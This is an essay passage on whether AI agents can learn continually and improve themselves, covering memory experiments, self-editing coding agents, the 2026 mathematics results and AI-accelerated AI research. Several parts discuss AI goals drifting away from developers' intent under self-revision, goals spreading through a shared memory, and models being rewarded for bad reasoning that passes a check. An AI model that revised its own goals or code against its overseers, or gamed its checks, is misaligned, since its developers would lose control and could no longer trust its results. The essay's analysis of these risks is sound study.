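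To separate these effects, the researchers limited how GPT-5.4 could update its memory. With ordinary rewriting, it solved 43.2 percent of puzzles after 400 steps. This rose to 50.0 percent when it could only add entries, and to 70.0 percent when it also could not see its earlier entries while writing new ones. Storing the raw attempts without any summary gave 76.6 percent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues had seen a more sudden failure in an older method that rewrites all its notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it achieved without notes. The playbook prevents this kind of collapse by keeping separate entries, but its performance can still decline. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested seven memory systems, including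 the playbook, and the performance of each fell from its peak in at least one setting.

Agents with fixed weights can suffer something like the forgetting that affects networks in training. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that ordinary memory updates made agents worse at older tasks, because new entries displaced or competed with useful old ones. Protecting entries that the agent had repeatedly verified reduced the loss, and nearly eliminated it for GPT-5 nano.

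Keeping raw records is the safest option so far, and agents given the choice mostly did this. But the records grow without limit, and they do not contain the general skill that someone might draw from them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to summarise well.

### Skills from people and skills from experience

A skill written by a person can make an agent much more capable, but the person did the learning. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and scaffolding. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved.

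With three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before it started each task. Success fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skills, whereas the human-written skills had raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, writing them took effort away from the task, or their advice was wrong but stated confidently.

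This is weak evidence about learning during deployment. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. They had no earlier attempts to learn from, so they could only write down the model's existing assumptions.

Practice can help an agent write better skills. Tao and colleagues had an agent attempt practice tasks, study the records of its failures and propose up to four revisions of each skill. Automatic checks scored the practice attempts. On 83 tasks from SkillsBench, GPT-6 Luna succeeded 60.7 percent of the time with the resulting skills and 56.4 percent with the human-written ones. An agent can evidently discover better procedures than people gave it. But this agent practiced before deployment, on tasks with a reliable score, which most users don't provide.

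A large library also makes the right skill harder to find. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) first made agents load the right human-written skills, then let them choose which to load, then mixed in distracting skills from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially over these steps, even though the right skills were always available. An agent that adds to its library every day will face the same difficulty unless it also gets better at searching.

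### Many copies with one memory

A company can run thousands of copies of an agent and let them read from and write to the same memory. Suppose each copy does 20 tasks a day, and a particular problem comes up in one task out of 1,000. A single agent would meet the problem about once every 50 days, while 1,000 copies would meet it about 20 times a day in total. Once one copy has stored a good solution, the others can use it.

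Copies that share a memory are an exception to the earlier point that parallel episodes cannot build on one another, because they can build on each other's discoveries each time they reload it. But if they reload it once a day, a chain of 30 discoveries that each depend on the one before still takes 30 days, however many copies there are. Sharing memory mainly helps with rare problems and with skills that agents can discover independently.

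Ouyang and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles pooling. Their agent made five parallel attempts at each shopping task, compared them, and wrote lessons from the comparison. Ordinary memory had raised the success rate of a single attempt from 39.0 to 49.7 percent. The parallel attempts raised it to 53.0 percent, a further gain less than a third as large. Copies working on different tasks would collect more varied experience and might gain more.

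A shared memory also needs a way to combine updates, since copies that rewrite the same file will overwrite each other's work. The playbook's separate entries help because software can merge many of them in parallel. Mistakes spread as easily as useful skills, so a bad procedure like the one in the shopping simulation would affect every copy that retrieved it. Goals could also spread through the shared memory.

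### How much of the experience becomes ability

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* belongs to a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The series defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment to its weights, context, memory, scaffolding or tools. An agent that keeps a file of notes on a codebase qualifies. A continual learner is effective to the degree that it updates constantly, learns useful things efficiently from those updates, and avoids catastrophically forgetting what it could do before.

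According to the series, AI agents together accumulate research experience much faster than any person does, reading and writing proposals, code, critiques and papers in enormous quantities. Yet when the series appeared, they still could not carry out whole research projects as well as capable people with years of practice. A person can draw a general lesson from a handful of successes and failures and apply it for the rest of a career. The series suggests that agents will probably need weight updates to do part of this, because models struggle to handle many interrelated ideas in their context.

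If this is right, agents already have plenty of experience but lack a good way to learn from it. Better research by a newer model would not show that agents are learning from that experience, since the improvement could come from training. A more direct test would be to give one copy of a model a year of accumulated research notes and another copy none, then compare their work on new projects.

Agents with text memories clearly meet the first half of the retention condition, because some of what they learn survives and helps with later tasks. The evidence that later learning builds on earlier learning is weaker. Voyager built new programs out of old ones, and ReasoningBank's strategies became more sophisticated with experience. But the gains in *Continual Learning Bench* often appeared early or not at all, and every model that managed its own memory for 400 steps ended below its peak. So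 far, the agents' learning looks more like that of Pope's lions, which learn to hunt about as well as their mothers, than like human culture, in which each generation builds on what the last one learned.

Developers may be able to improve models' note-taking without a new kind of network. They could give a model a task, let it write notes, give it a related task with those notes, and reward it for success on both. Gradient descent would then favour notes that help with later work. Many of the failures above came from poor choices about what to keep and how to summarise it, and such training could improve those choices.

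## Judging new ideas without an answer key

An agent that stores bad lessons gets worse with experience, so lasting progress also depends on telling good ideas from bad ones. Byrnes put this at the center of his January 2025 restatement. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* he argues that open-ended progress needs three ingredients:

- Generation: producing new ideas and passing them on.
- Selection: keeping the ideas that work better.
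- Accumulation: building new ideas on the ones kept, with no fixed end.

Evolution has all three, since new variation keeps arising on top of variation that has already succeeded. Science has them too. Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new information.

In this version, the sharp left turn is the move to AI systems that have all three ingredients. Byrnes thinks Pope's account of the human leap covers how much people pass on to one another but leaves out how they select ideas and build on them. An AI that only generates ideas can still be useful while people do the selecting. Without them, nonsense can pile up, as when misleading AI-generated pictures flooded image-search results.

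Byrnes judged that no public model of early 2025 had the full set to any significant degree. He granted that models could often notice a mistake in their own reasoning, but the correction did not last. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a scientific community can leave it out of the next textbook. Agents that keep notes have since become able to retain corrections to a limited extent.

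### Outside evidence and a sense of what is plausible

Byrnes separates two ways of selecting ideas. One is to test them against new evidence from outside, such as experimental results or a company's sales. The other is to judge whether they are consistent, fit what is already known, and seem plausible or elegant. Most research uses both, but natural selection uses only outside evidence. Mathematicians relied almost entirely on their own judgment for centuries because they had no software to check their proofs.

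Byrnes calls this kind of judgment discernment and compares it to a loss function inside the mind. It can leave a person confused and dissatisfied for a long time, until they find a better way of thinking about the problem. Discernment is different from quickness. Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of much of modern mathematics, described himself as clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas as if at play. Byrnes, drawing on essays by a mathematician who writes as JonahS, attributes Grothendieck's success to exceptional discernment.

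Free software can now check mathematical proofs, but Byrnes argues that nothing similar exists for law, military strategy, macroeconomics, moral philosophy or the question of how to deploy a powerful AI safely. An AI would need discernment to make open-ended progress in these subjects, because it would have no checker to rely on.

Byrnes also considers the cynical objection that human discernment may achieve little by itself, since the subjects without good tests are largely the ones that have made little progress in 50 years. He finds some truth in this but thinks it is much too strong. If the objection is right, an AI with humanlike judgment would also make slow progress in these subjects, and a sharp left turn might be confined to fields where evidence is easy to get.

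### Judging better than producing

Pope states the selection condition more precisely in a comment that Byrnes quotes. For a system to learn a subject on its own, it must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many outputs, score them, and train on the best. Researchers call this difference a generator-discriminator gap, where "discriminator" means a judge of outputs.

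Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are correct, 60 percent contain obvious errors, and 10 percent contain subtle errors. The judge, which may be the same model, accepts every correct answer and rejects nine out of ten answers with obvious errors. It cannot recognise the subtle errors, so it accepts all the answers that contain them. Suppose also that after training on the accepted answers, the model produces each kind of answer in the same proportion as it appeared among them.

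Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 30 correct ones, 6 with obvious errors and 10 with subtle errors. After training, the model is therefore right 30 times out of 46, or 65 percent of the time. Further rounds give:

| Rounds of training | Correct | Obvious errors | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 65.2% | 13.0% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 73.9% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

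The success rate stops rising at 75 percent, and more samples or more rounds don't change that. At that point the judge accepts nearly everything the model produces, and a quarter of what it accepts is wrong.

The limit comes from mistakes the judge makes consistently. If its mistakes were instead random, and it accepted 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by nine, and the success rate would rise from 30 percent to 79 percent and then to 97 percent.

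Training with a judge that accepts certain errors at a higher rate than correct answers makes the system worse. Suppose subtle errors tend to sound more confident than correct answers, so the judge accepts all of them but only 80 percent of the correct answers. Ten more rounds of training would then lower the success rate from 75 percent to about 24 percent, below its level before any training.

Pope allowed that a system's judgment might improve as its outputs improve. Byrnes puts much more weight on this. People who spend years thinking about mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are plausible and important, even if they never get outside confirmation that they were right. In the example, a judge that learned to recognise half the kinds of subtle error would raise the limit from 75 to about 86 percent. A judge could improve without outside help by finding contradictions. If two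 answers it accepted cannot both be true, at least one contains an error that it missed when checking them separately.

### Where training gets its verdicts

Developers have mostly avoided the problem of a fallible judge by choosing subjects in which a computer can determine what is right. In the games played by AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, the rules determined who had won. AlphaZero's network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search used these suggestions to explore possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero played against itself using this search. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the game's result, which made later searches better.

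The search created the gap Pope describes, and the result of each game kept the network and the search from settling on a shared mistake. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength within days without studying any human games. Byrnes attributes this to the built-in simulator and its test for checkmate, which gave the program unlimited and perfectly reliable feedback.

Proof checkers extend the method to mathematics. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so a model can propose many proofs and train on those that pass. Byrnes cites AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover as early systems of this kind. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion geometry program together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

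NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports Anthropic's caution, published with a later proof, that the proof checker Lean confirms the statements in the formal files but not that they capture everything the accompanying paper claims. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth proving.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs even less, only a known final answer or a set of tests for a program. Nothing checks the steps in between, so a model can be rewarded for bad reasoning if its answer happens to pass the check. Byrnes thought OpenAI had probably trained its reasoning model o1 this way, in the hope that better reasoning would carry over to questions without known answers. It did carry over to new problems in science and mathematics. He had also read, but was not sure, that such models had become slightly worse at poetry. This is weak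 evidence about transfer, and it concerns the first generation of reasoning models.

These methods still need a supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own small programming puzzles and then try to solve them, and they checked its answers by running code. In each puzzle, the model had to find a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fitted a few examples. The model's reward for proposing a puzzle was 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it always or never succeeded. A puzzle that it solved one time in four therefore earned 0.75. This pushed the model towards puzzles that were hard for it but not impossible.

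Training on these puzzles also made the models better at mathematics. Two models with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points across several mathematics tests. Their improved reasoning evidently transferred beyond the puzzles the checker could grade. But the mathematics problems also had definite answers, so the result doesn't show whether such training would help a model judge a legal argument or a business plan.

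### The mathematics results of 2026

Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture. That remained true for more than a year. As late as January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged models to be at about the level of contest problems, according to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026).

In February, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes Litt as calling it the only interesting result that AI had produced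 autonomously up to then.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems exactly. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing use at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

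Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. OpenAI's algorithm solves it in time whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, and can also count the solutions, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

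A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, came in November. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* credits it to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. The earlier results are better evidence about autonomous work, and they show that Byrnes's remark is out of date.

### Judgment before the checker

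Whether these systems have discernment in Byrnes's sense depends on how they chose among their ideas. If they had merely submitted attempts to Lean until one passed, the proofs would show little about their judgment. The order of events suggests that they did more than this.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of an earlier set of results, from August 2026. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI followed the same order with a much longer proof that certain quantum field theories exist mathematically. According to an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), its models produced the proof of the first main part in ordinary language on September 9, and the Lean version was complete on October 16. The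 model had therefore settled on a correct argument 37 days before a checker confirmed it. But OpenAI did not rely on the model's judgment alone, and held back the release until the check was done.

The search for a 3-SAT algorithm also required judgment. Running a proposed algorithm on examples can reveal wrong answers, but no number of examples can establish how long it will take in the worst case. That requires an argument, and somebody has to decide whether the argument holds. Root.cz reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis.

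An August result from Anthropic involved both kinds of selection. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After a second request, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis. The copies got outside evidence by running thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and they relied on judgment when they refereed one another's work.

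The models also reached conclusions that went against expert opinion. Erdős's conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis were both widely believed. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists a result on a question he and a fellow researcher posed in 2007; the answer was the opposite of what most of the field expected. A judge trained only to agree with human mathematicians would probably have discouraged these conclusions.

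The reliability of this judgment is harder to measure. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family of results answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent. The prompt told it to resolve each problem even if it was open, so a model with poor judgment could have submitted thousands of false proofs. To measure the model's judgment, we would need to know how often it declared a wrong proof finished, and the number of published results does not show that.

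The known error rate among the published manuscripts is low. By the time of Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722, all from the group without Lean proofs. Mowshowitz notes that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, and that the model spent much of its reasoning on verification. More of the manuscripts could contain errors, though. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs.

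The proofs also show how the model performs without a checker. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found the paper unreadable without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. She also said that it invents a completely new and bizarre code, which is hard to explain as a recombination of familiar parts. So the model was very good at finding a correct argument, which a computer can confirm, but poor at explaining it, and explanations are hard for a computer to score. We would expect this if training on checkable tasks mainly improved judgment about correctness. The poor explanation may also be easy to fix, since OpenAI asked the model for solutions and has promised better exposition in future releases.

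People also chose the problems. Mowshowitz thinks it remains unproven that AI is better than people at making conjectures or at final verification. Russell Impagliazzo, a computer scientist who co-proposed the exponential time hypothesis, expects AI to do most of the solving and people to verify and explain, at least until next year. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he said that the thought process behind a human solution is often worth more than the solution, since other researchers build on the thought process.

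The October release is weakest as evidence that the model can accumulate knowledge. Byrnes's mathematicians end the month with knowledge that changes how they approach the next problem, but an agent that works from one prompt for a few hours does not. Some of OpenAI's families do contain further consequences of a main result, so the model could extend its own work to some degree. A better test would be to give the model a new area of mathematics, let it choose its own questions for a year, and check whether its later theorems depended on its earlier ones.

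### New data or better judgment

Pope treats new data as the main limit on how fast an AI could surpass human knowledge. He counts AIs gathering their own training data among the few routes to very fast progress. In his example, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering outpaces human research by setting up a rapid cycle of collecting and analysing biological data.

Byrnes argues that counting an AI's laboratory datasets and training runs would not measure its lead, because evidence is the fuel of research but judgment is "the engine and steering wheel". A researcher needs judgment to decide which measurements would be useful and to work out what the results mean. In every field, some people have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Often the data needed are already in published papers, but nobody has analysed them well, as Byrnes regularly finds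 in his neuroscience work. Evolution works without understanding only because it can go through an enormous number of failures.

A reader of Pope's essay gave an example of how much experiments can slow research down. In it, a person takes a week to design an experiment with a 50 percent chance of success, while an AI takes an hour to design one with a 75 percent chance. Either experiment takes three weeks to run. The person averages 0.5 successes per 28 days and the AI about 0.75 per 21 days, so the AI is only about twice as productive, although it designs experiments more than a hundred times as fast.

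The result in this example depends on the person being right half the time. If only 5 percent of the person's experiments succeeded and 75 percent of the AI's still did, the AI would be 20 times as productive, even with the same three-week wait. Judgment matters most in fields where most experiments fail, which are the fields Byrnes has in mind. Pope's limit applies more where researchers already know which experiment to run and have to wait for the result.

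The mathematics results support Byrnes's view for subjects that depend on reasoning alone, because the models needed no new measurements to go beyond what people knew. They provide little evidence about the rest of science. A Defector article describes mixed results in physics, where an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without reaching a realistic quantum theory of gravity. It argues that physics will always need experiments to decide between theories that are equally sound on paper.

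### A sudden advance or ordinary engineering

In 2023, Byrnes suggested in the comments on Pope's essay that rapid progress might begin when somebody got autonomous learning, meaning improvement that continues without new training data, to work reliably in a language model. AlphaZero was one of the first systems to do this well, and it reached superhuman play in days. A similar advance for language models would not be limited to one game, so it could affect every subject at once. Byrnes did not think existing techniques would be enough. He expected a model trained repeatedly on its own preferred answers to soon go badly wrong.

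One reader saw nothing special about autonomous learning. Any sudden and very large improvement in algorithms would speed up progress, and the reader knew no reason to expect one in autonomous learning more than elsewhere. Developers had not worked on it much in public because learning from ordinary text took less computing power. If text ran short, they could set up a model to prove theorems and train it on its successes. This might take up to 100 times as much computing power as learning from text, or perhaps only five times as much. The reader guessed that making it reasonably efficient would be "nothing that special", a moderately large project for a company like OpenAI.

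Byrnes answered by comparing two ways to spend a week looking for a good new experiment in AI. A person could read randomly chosen papers at exactly one second per word, or could follow promising threads, stop to think, and reread confusing passages. The second way would obviously work far better, so he expected this kind of learning to be far more efficient than predicting text. The reader agreed that this was true of people, and accepted that an AI that suddenly learned as efficiently as a person would improve explosively. But current AI systems got more from predicting text, and the reader expected their ability to learn the second way to develop gradually.

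Events since then fit the reader's account better in one respect. Training on checkable problems became a standard part of development, and there was no single run in which it began to work. The mathematics results still went quickly from contest problems to hundreds of open ones, in about nine months. But some of that speed came from people being late to try the models on these problems, so abilities that had grown over several models became visible within weeks. According to *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result on Erdős's conjecture soon after its announcement. Mowshowitz notes that models already on the market could solve at least one of the ten August problems.

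Byrnes's larger prediction is of an advance that would bring all three ingredients to every subject, including those without a checker. If this general discernment arrives, law, economics and philosophy should improve together without anyone building a test for them. Ordinary engineering should instead improve subjects one at a time, as developers find ways to score them. Progress so far looks like ordinary engineering, with mathematics and theoretical computer science well ahead of physics.

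## Reflection and self-modification

A model that can judge its own mathematics might also judge and change the way it works. This self-revision condition matters for a sharp left turn because, unlike most improvements, a change to the learning process can increase how fast a system improves.

Suppose a system gains 10 points of ability a month. A revision that adds 20 points once puts it permanently 20 points ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A revision that raises the monthly gain to 12 points puts it only 2 points ahead after a month, but 24 after a year and 48 after two. If the extra ability also helps the system find the next such revision, the gains compound.

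### Four things a system can revise

| What the system revises | Example | How this could raise the rate of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Its methods of thinking | An agent starts to write down what it expects before each experiment | It notices more of its mistakes, so later experiments teach it more |
| Its goals | An agent told to fix a bug decides to find out why such bugs keep appearing | It works on questions whose answers help with later tasks |
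| Its own code | An agent writes itself a better memory or search tool | Later sessions keep more of what it learns, or get through more work |
| The training of its successor | An agent finds a training method that needs half as much data | The next model learns more from the same resources and may find further improvements |

A new method of thinking helps later sessions only if the agent stores it in its notes or weights. New goals affect the speed of learning least directly, because they mainly change what a system learns about, and a badly chosen goal can slow learning down. New goals can also lead the system away from what its developers want.

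An agent's "own code" usually means its scaffolding, which the agent can rewrite in minutes. Nobody can read and edit a network's weights line by line as they would a program. Changing a successor's training can affect all of its abilities, but pretraining takes weeks or months and produces a different system from the one that proposed the change.

### Whether research requires reflection

Soares's argument about self-revision is more about an AI changing its methods and goals than changing its code. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky proposed a training process that he considered relatively safe and asked how it could go wrong. In this process, developers train a model with about 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3 to predict text. They then use around ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like a particular alignment researcher,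 whom the discussion calls Alice.

Alice studies neural networks by working out what individual neurons do. Early in training, a model trained to predict her work learns shallow facts about her, such as what her favourite colour is or that she moves on to another neuron when she finishes one. These facts are enough to predict routine work. A model could learn to analyse 1,000 neurons the way people had analysed 10.

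Once Alice has decoded all the neurons, she has to decide what to do next. Her plan barely covers this step, and nobody has been in her position before. Soares thinks the model either has learned the general habits that Alice uses at such moments or will do something that looks like research but leads nowhere, such as decoding the first neuron again. Alice's habits include asking what the project is for, building a broader picture of the problem, and finding and removing obstacles.

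These habits are useful for almost any goal, so text about people is full of examples that a model can learn from. Soares therefore expected training to produce them well before a reliable aversion to obviously dangerous actions. He was about 85 percent confident that training an AI to do research of this kind would be dangerous by default.

Soares adds in a note that by self-modification he means developing new concepts and starting to think in new ways, as human researchers often do. It does not require an AI to understand and rewrite its source code. But he suspects that in practice people might simply let an AI try out changes to its code and keep the ones that work.

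Karnofsky doubted that good research needs so much reflection. He could imagine a system doing alignment research of any quality while being dumb in many ways and not prone to large changes in its own thinking. He did not picture creative work as involving the moves that Soares considered essential. He also believed that several machine-learning researchers, including Christiano, had understood the intuition and rejected it, though he was not at all sure of this.

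Soares's confidence came from a game he had played in his head. One player describes a way the trained AI could go wrong, the other points to training data that would have prevented it, and they continue until one of them has to say something far-fetched. Soares granted that the game is tricky because the players make everything up. It is a reasonable way to find possible failures, but it provides only weak evidence that they are 85 percent likely.

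A commenter on the *Discussion* disagreed with Soares about what slows research down. In the commenter's account, Soares thinks the slow step is noticing that a model of the world is wrong and letting go of it. The commenter thought the slow step is finding useful partial models among an enormous number of possibilities, and that replacing the faulty parts afterward is fairly quick. If the commenter is right, an AI could speed up research a lot by searching faster, with only moderate reflection.

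A later reviewer of the discussion agreed with Soares about methods, arguing that even a purely mental task requires plans for how to think about it and some reflection on whether those plans are working. This is plausible, but it supports only half of Soares's argument, since a mathematician can abandon a method of proof without reconsidering whether to do mathematics. Soares thinks reflection on methods is hard to separate from reflection on goals, because asking how a research agenda fits one's larger goals can easily turn into asking whether those goals are right.

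The mathematics results of 2026 fit Karnofsky's view better than Soares's. OpenAI's model found new constructions in a few hours from a single prompt, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it reconsidered its goals. But people had chosen the problems, so the model seldom had to decide where the research should go next. Similarly, when Claude's 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis failed, a person asked it to try again.

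Karnofsky said Soares should change his mind if an AI that still seemed silly in important ways and showed few signs of reflection made the main contribution to a solid alignment paper. He said he would change his own mind if AI systems were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, yet produced nothing comparable in alignment. AI-led work in mathematics has arguably met the first half of that second condition, so the quality of AI-led alignment research is now direct evidence about the disagreement.

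### Agents that rewrite their own code

Researchers have since done what Soares suspected people would. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. This program rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so will increase its expected success. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces how later systems replaced the proof with experiments.

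Real agents can't prove in advance that a change to themselves will help. A new testing tool sounds helpful for a coding agent, for example, but it may confuse the model using it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore had an agent modify itself and then tested the result.

Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

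1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working descendants, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

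After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real projects, up from 20 percent. In a separate run, the success rate on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files, make several attempts at a problem, and have a model choose the best attempt.

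To test whether the agents had become better at improving themselves, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and it finished below the full system. Another version, in which each agent could build only on the latest working one, also did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors in the full system scored lower than their own parents.

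The improved code also helped models that had not helped write it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5 percent with the evolved code, and o3-mini's score rose from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original score on Polyglot, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

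Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves other programs but does not modify its own code. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores each version, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. Language models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores the resulting programs and uses the best correct ones in the next prompts.

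*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports the results of AlphaEvolve's search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Of 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

AlphaEvolve has also worked on data-centre scheduling, circuit design, and low-level code for matrix multiplication on chips, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). These are inputs to AI training, so AlphaEvolve could indirectly help improve the models it uses, but only when developers train new ones.

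A high score from such a search can overstate the real improvement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes for Google's Gemini models. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The paper describes looking at measures that AlphaEvolve was not optimizing, finding out why they lagged behind, and fixing the scoring before starting a larger run.

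A more important limitation for self-revision is that each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine follows a fixed, human-written procedure to come up with its next improvement. The agents get better at carrying out improvements because that is programming, the skill they are tested on. If they were tested on writing poetry, a higher score would not make an agent better at editing its code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the improvement procedure editable too. One program contains both the part that does the task and the part that modifies the program. They tested the system on programming, reviewing scientific papers, designing rewards for robots and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine in programming. It did clearly better in paper review and robotics, except when people had customized the Darwin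 Gödel Machine for the task.

The modifying part added to itself a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had helped. The researchers then took programs evolved on paper review and robotics and had them build graders for mathematics. The programs were still good at producing improved graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the modifying part. This is the most direct evidence so far that a self-editing agent can learn something general about how to improve, though Zhang and colleagues do not regard it as evidence that improvement speeds itself up.

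| System | What it could edit | What scored the edits | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's Python code, including its tools and workflow | Programming benchmarks | The language model, the improvement procedure, the archive and the choice of parents |
| AlphaEvolve | A program that people chose | An evaluator that people wrote | The language models and AlphaEvolve's own search |
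| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the improvement procedure | Tests for each kind of task | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. It can therefore favor a mediocre agent with excellent descendants over a good agent whose descendants never improve, which comes closer to selecting for the rate of improvement. Live-SWE-Agent, which the survey also covers, rewrites its tools while working on a problem, so it revises itself during deployment.

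In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents experiments, the language model stayed frozen. Better code lets the agent use more of the model's abilities, but those abilities are fixed, so we should expect the gains to shrink as the code approaches that limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests letting the agent rewrite its training scripts and so update the model, but leaves this for later work because of the cost. A single SWE-bench run already took about two weeks without any training.

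### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. In 2023 Pope accepted that this could lead to very fast progress, which would speed up sharply at about the time AI systems contribute more to the research than people do. He held that the human leap had a different mechanism. People have never been able to redesign their own brains, so they could not use gains in intelligence to build smarter brains.

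Pope expected the AI version to be easier to manage, since researchers can experiment on existing systems. He also expected the gains to be less general, because he thinks human abilities are broad as a result of science and culture expanding what people could learn from.

The bend need not be very sharp. Suppose people contribute 1 unit of research throughout, and AI systems start at 0.1 and double their contribution every six months. Total research grows by 9 percent in the first six-month period, 44 percent in the fourth, when the AI contribution passes the human one, and 76 percent in the sixth. The change is large but takes three years, and anyone who tracked the AI contribution would expect it.

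In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside study of such a loop, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

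The most precise evidence that METR could publish comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on Anthropic's version of this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these had finished training between July and October.

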